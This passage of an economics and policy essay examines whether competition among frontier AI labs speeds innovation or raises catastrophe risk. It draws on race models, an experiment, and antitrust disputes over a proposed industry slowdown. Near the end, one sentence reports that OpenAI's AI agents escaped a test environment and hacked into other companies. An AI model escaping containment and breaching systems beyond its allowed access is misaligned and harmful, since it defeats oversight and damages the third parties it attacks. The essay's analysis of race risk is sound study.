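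The fitted curve should not be read so literally. A lab with revenue of 100 that spends 60 on running its models and 80 on training new ones has a margin of 40 percent before training costs and minus 40 percent after them. One minus the Lerner index is therefore either 0.6 or 1.4, and both values fall outside the British data, which run only from 0.87 to 0.99. Extending the curve to 1.1, where an industry loses 10 percent on its sales, gives less than 1 percent of the patents predicted at the peak. That prediction is absurd for a lab that makes a loss because it spends so much on research.

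The 2005 model leaves out why investors accept such losses. They expect AI to earn far more in future than it does now, so they will fund research that current sales could never pay for. In the model, consumers spend a fixed amount on each industry, and a leader can never earn more than that. The model's firms also care only about profit, whereas OpenAI began as a non-profit. Meta gave its Llama models away partly because it makes its money from advertising, so the zero price is weak evidence of how hard it competes to sell models.

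Labs also depend on suppliers, whereas firms in the model use only labour. A lab's margin may be thin because its rivals charge little or because its chip and cloud computing suppliers charge a lot. Some suppliers also invest in labs or compete with them. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Google develops its own models. Corrigan therefore treats computing power as one of four chokepoints, along with data, access to models and distribution, and recommends more competition among computing providers.

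An antitrust authority could reasonably find too little competition among suppliers of computing power and plenty among the labs that buy it. Action against a supplier would not depend on which side of the inverted U the labs are on. Regulators are already examining the markets that supply AI labs. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American and European investigations into the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry, and France hosted a G7 competition summit on AI's key inputs (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

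Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of measures instead of any single one. It would track market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in firms' positions, how easily customers switch, and access to essential inputs. This suits AI better than a profit margin does. But Aoki would let the weight on each measure vary between technologies and over time, so two authorities could disagree about whether to act from the same dashboard.

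### Distillation and the value of a lead

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets a lab catch up without repeating all the research that produced the stronger model. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a limited copy of an OpenAI model, for less than $600 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had generated.

In the 2005 model, distillation would raise the catch-up rate h. Faster copying raises the peak of the inverted-U, which seems to contradict the fear that Aghion, Jones and Jones express. The contradiction largely disappears when copying becomes very fast. The table applies the 2005 formulas to two firms that do not collude, with each technological step doubling output per hour of labour.

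| Catch-up rate (h) | Level firm's research | Laggard's total rate of progress | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.686 |
| 0.60 | 0.566 | 0.730 | 0.888 |
| 0.95 | 0.429 | 1.015 | 0.930 |
| 2.00 | 0.236 | 2.012 | 0.765 |
| 5.00 | 0.099 | 5.001 | 0.381 |

Copying discourages research by level firms, because any lead they gain will not last. But it also brings laggards level sooner, and in the model only level firms push the best technology forward. The benefit is larger up to a copying rate of about 0.95. Beyond that, laggards catch up so quickly that more copying saves little time, and the lost research by level firms outweighs the benefit. If the firms collude fully, the turning point falls to about 0.3.

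Part of the benefit of copying comes from the model's assumption that leaders do no research until a rival catches up. Frontier labs keep working when they get ahead. OpenAI, for example, released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months. If a leader is already doing research, copying prompts less new research but still cuts the reward for a breakthrough. The concern in the 2017 paper therefore fits frontier AI better than the rising part of the table does.

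The effect of distillation on innovation depends on how long a lead lasts. A rival cannot distil a model until it can obtain the model's outputs, and the leader can earn money in the meantime. Some distillation may do more good than harm if that period is long enough to repay the cost of training, but investors may hesitate to pay for the next model if rivals can copy it within weeks.

The AT&T settlement is a partial precedent for making copying easier, since it opened thousands of patents to other firms and more inventions followed. But Corrigan reports this increase for fields outside telecommunications, where the new users were not taking AT&T's customers. A lab that distils a competitor's model, however, usually wants to sell to the same customers. Griffith and Van Reenen's advice on patents fits this case better. They say innovators need a reward, but patent policy should not let leading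 firms lock in their positions. For AI, that would mean protecting a lab's lead long enough to pay for the research, without helping it keep competitors out afterwards.

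## Whether more competing labs make the AI race faster or more dangerous

The inverted-U is about how fast firms innovate, but people who worry about an AI race ask whether labs are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to make it safe. The 2005 model cannot answer that question, because no innovation in it does any harm.

In the numerical example with a catch-up rate of 0.283, total innovation is almost the same under full collusion as under none, so someone who wanted slower AI progress could favour either end of the curve. The two ends may differ in safety, though. Level firms that collude each earn a quarter of what consumers spend, and could use some of that profit for safety work. Level firms that don't collude earn nothing, so they would struggle to afford a pause for testing. But without collusion, one firm is a step ahead 74 percent of the time, and a leader has some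 room to be careful. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

### The curve applied to the United States and China

*The real cost of AI* (2026), an article on the website AI World, is one of the few pieces about the AI race to mention the inverted-U by name. It argues that innovation peaks when rivals are neck-and-neck, and that AI has become so cheap because the United States and China are about as evenly matched as rivals can be. It warns that if either country pulled decisively ahead, "the curve points downward".

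The article confuses how close rivals are with how hard they compete. The curve plots innovation against how hard they compete, so a country that pulls ahead does not move along it. Even at the peak, only a third of industries in the 2005 model are neck-and-neck. The article also places the two countries at the theory's best case and on the "steep part" of the curve, which can't both be right because the curve is flat at its peak.

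The article is right that an even contest can speed up innovation. When competition is at the level that maximises innovation, an industry with evenly matched firms innovates exactly twice as fast in the 2005 model as an uneven one. But this is partly because the model assumes that leaders stop doing research. In the example, a laggard still does slightly more than half as much research as an evenly matched firm, contrary to AI World's claim that the trailing side gives up.

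The drop in prices is weaker evidence for the effect of Chinese competition than it looks. AI World reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Its main example of Chinese rivalry is DeepSeek's V3 model, which came out in December 2024, after that drop. American labs were also competing with one another throughout the period. Because each country has several labs, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model is a poor measure of how much competition any one lab faces.

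### Models in which more labs mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016, is an early model of the AI race. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

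In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

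Once there are more than a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from AGI on average. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

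The assumption that total resources are fixed matters because fragmentation might slow the race if ten small labs together could raise less money and buy fewer chips than three large ones. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, they also make AGI safer because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of Corrigan's advice to encourage more competition in AI.

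Even in theory, adding firms does not always make a race faster. In some of Delbono and Lambertini's simulations, total research spending fell with every firm added.

### How large the effect could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of competition between labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

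A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the necessary reduction the hurdle, measured as if every lab waited. For each of N competing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first part, Nr, is the cost of receiving money later. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. r is multiplied by N because a lab that slows down alone removes only 1/N of the danger that all the labs would remove by slowing down together.

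The second part is the reward for getting ahead. κ is the effect of a one-month head start on a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, N − 1 is the number of rivals it could take the prize from, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, waiting for money adds 0.75 percentage points to the hurdle and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

| Labs | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
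|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. No lab can then win the prize by being faster, and the labs take the whole danger into account.

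These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The row for three racing labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the table. The benefit also depends on safety research progressing during a delay. Without that progress, waiting only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

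The table also divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so each lab is responsible for less of it as their number grows. Gan also considers the case where each lab has a fixed hazard of its own. The first part of the hurdle then stays constant, and the contest part peaks at three labs. By Gan's formula, it is 6.8 percent a month with two labs, 7.5 with three, 7.2 with four and 6.8 with five. An extra lab gives each lab another rival to take the prize from, but it also lowers each lab's chance of winning, so the prize becomes a smaller part of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe.

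Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, which run from one lab to five, because every lab is another possible source of disaster. So with more than three labs, each one may slow down while the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous. The hump in the contest incentive does not support the 2005 theory, though it looks like an inverted-U, because it comes from the number of labs, and Gan's labs are all identical, with no leaders or laggards.

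### Whether rivals can restrain each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, but real labs can respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. Safety knowledge in their model advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge.

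If the danger is low relative to the profits, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but mutual restraint is. Firms that are level then advance no faster than safety knowledge, and a firm that gets too far ahead pauses. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talks between labs would probably be most useful in this middle range.

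Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model make a single choice and cannot respond to what they later learn. Labs can respond during a race that lasts for years, so the newer result seems the better guide.

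A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart. In its model, two rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, even when each can see immediately that the other has stopped. If they learn this very slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Both papers model only two firms, so they cannot show whether a third would make restraint harder.

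### An experiment on falling behind

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

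The data supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. In the full statistical models, however, being ahead had a significant effect only when the researchers controlled for players' first choices, and then only barely (p = 0.048). An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices more reliably. This fits the idea that rivals copy each other's restraint or recklessness, but that idea needs a new experiment designed to test it.

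Fernández Domingos and Han cite the 2005 paper for the point that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. Their experiment does not test the inverted-U, since every race had two players and the same rules. A setback in the experiment also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race that worries Gan, a reckless lab endangers everyone.

### Agreements to slow down

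If competition makes labs go faster than they would like, they could agree to slow down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). American labs and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down.

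On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law to cover certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman added that labs did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

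Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption.

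The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). This may be a weakness, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Executives who each say they favour a slower pace have not necessarily agreed to anything. On 3 October, the case was still at the complaint stage and the court had not certified a class of subscribers (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026).

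Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that even a weak legal threat could discourage labs from working together. The paper covers many kinds of cooperation, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is probably the hardest to defend, because it limits what competitors produce. Exchanging details of unreleased models is also risky, since competitors could use them to coordinate their business plans. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes restraint easier.

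Felstead proposes official guidance on what labs may do and new legislation modelled on existing American rules for information sharing and joint research. A law on cooperative research already provides some protection. Under that law, Gan points out, the Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harms. It is less clear that an agreement about the pace of research would qualify.

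In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic had already urged regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law permits. But such guidance would give labs only limited protection, because it does not bind courts or stop customers from suing.

### What the labs have done so far

On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

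Gan expects a common rule on safety spending to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race. If every lab in the three-lab scenario raised its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would also move more computing power from customers to capability research, which would offset part of the benefit. If a common rule covered research as well, the probability would be 4 percent. Little real-world evidence is available to compare with these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had adopted common safety measures but that evidence on their long-term effects was limited.

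A lab can also slow down on its own, which avoids the antitrust problem. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are hopeful that one firm can slow the race by acting alone, because in their model rivals also slow down when a firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's scenario, rivals slow down only partly. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety benefit of a common rule. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the lab instead cuts its capability research to 10 percent of computing power, the probability falls only to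 68 percent.

### What the curve adds to the legal argument

The case against a joint slowdown is that customers lose better products and the companies decide how much competition to allow. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who also fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms. The inverted-U adds little here, since an agreement to do less research reduces research by design. The labs can't use the curve to defend such an agreement either. In the 2005 model, collusion affects prices, but each firm still chooses its own research. Even an industry on the falling side of the curve would therefore innovate less if its firms agreed to limit research. Kang's finding that cartels innovated more has the same limitation, because those cartels fixed prices.

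The case for a slowdown is that each lab's speed endangers the others and the public, much as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours. American courts may not accept this argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work, and held that defendants cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Congress could still make an exception for AI. It would have to consider more than the labs' interests when setting the pace, since Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own payoff and leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better models, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

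The inverted-U matters to anyone who accepts the argument about shared danger but hopes to slow AI indirectly, by letting labs charge higher prices. Weaker price competition would slow research if the labs are on the rising side of the curve and speed it up if they are on the falling side, and nobody has established which side they are on. The effect of a direct limit on research would not depend on their position on the curve.
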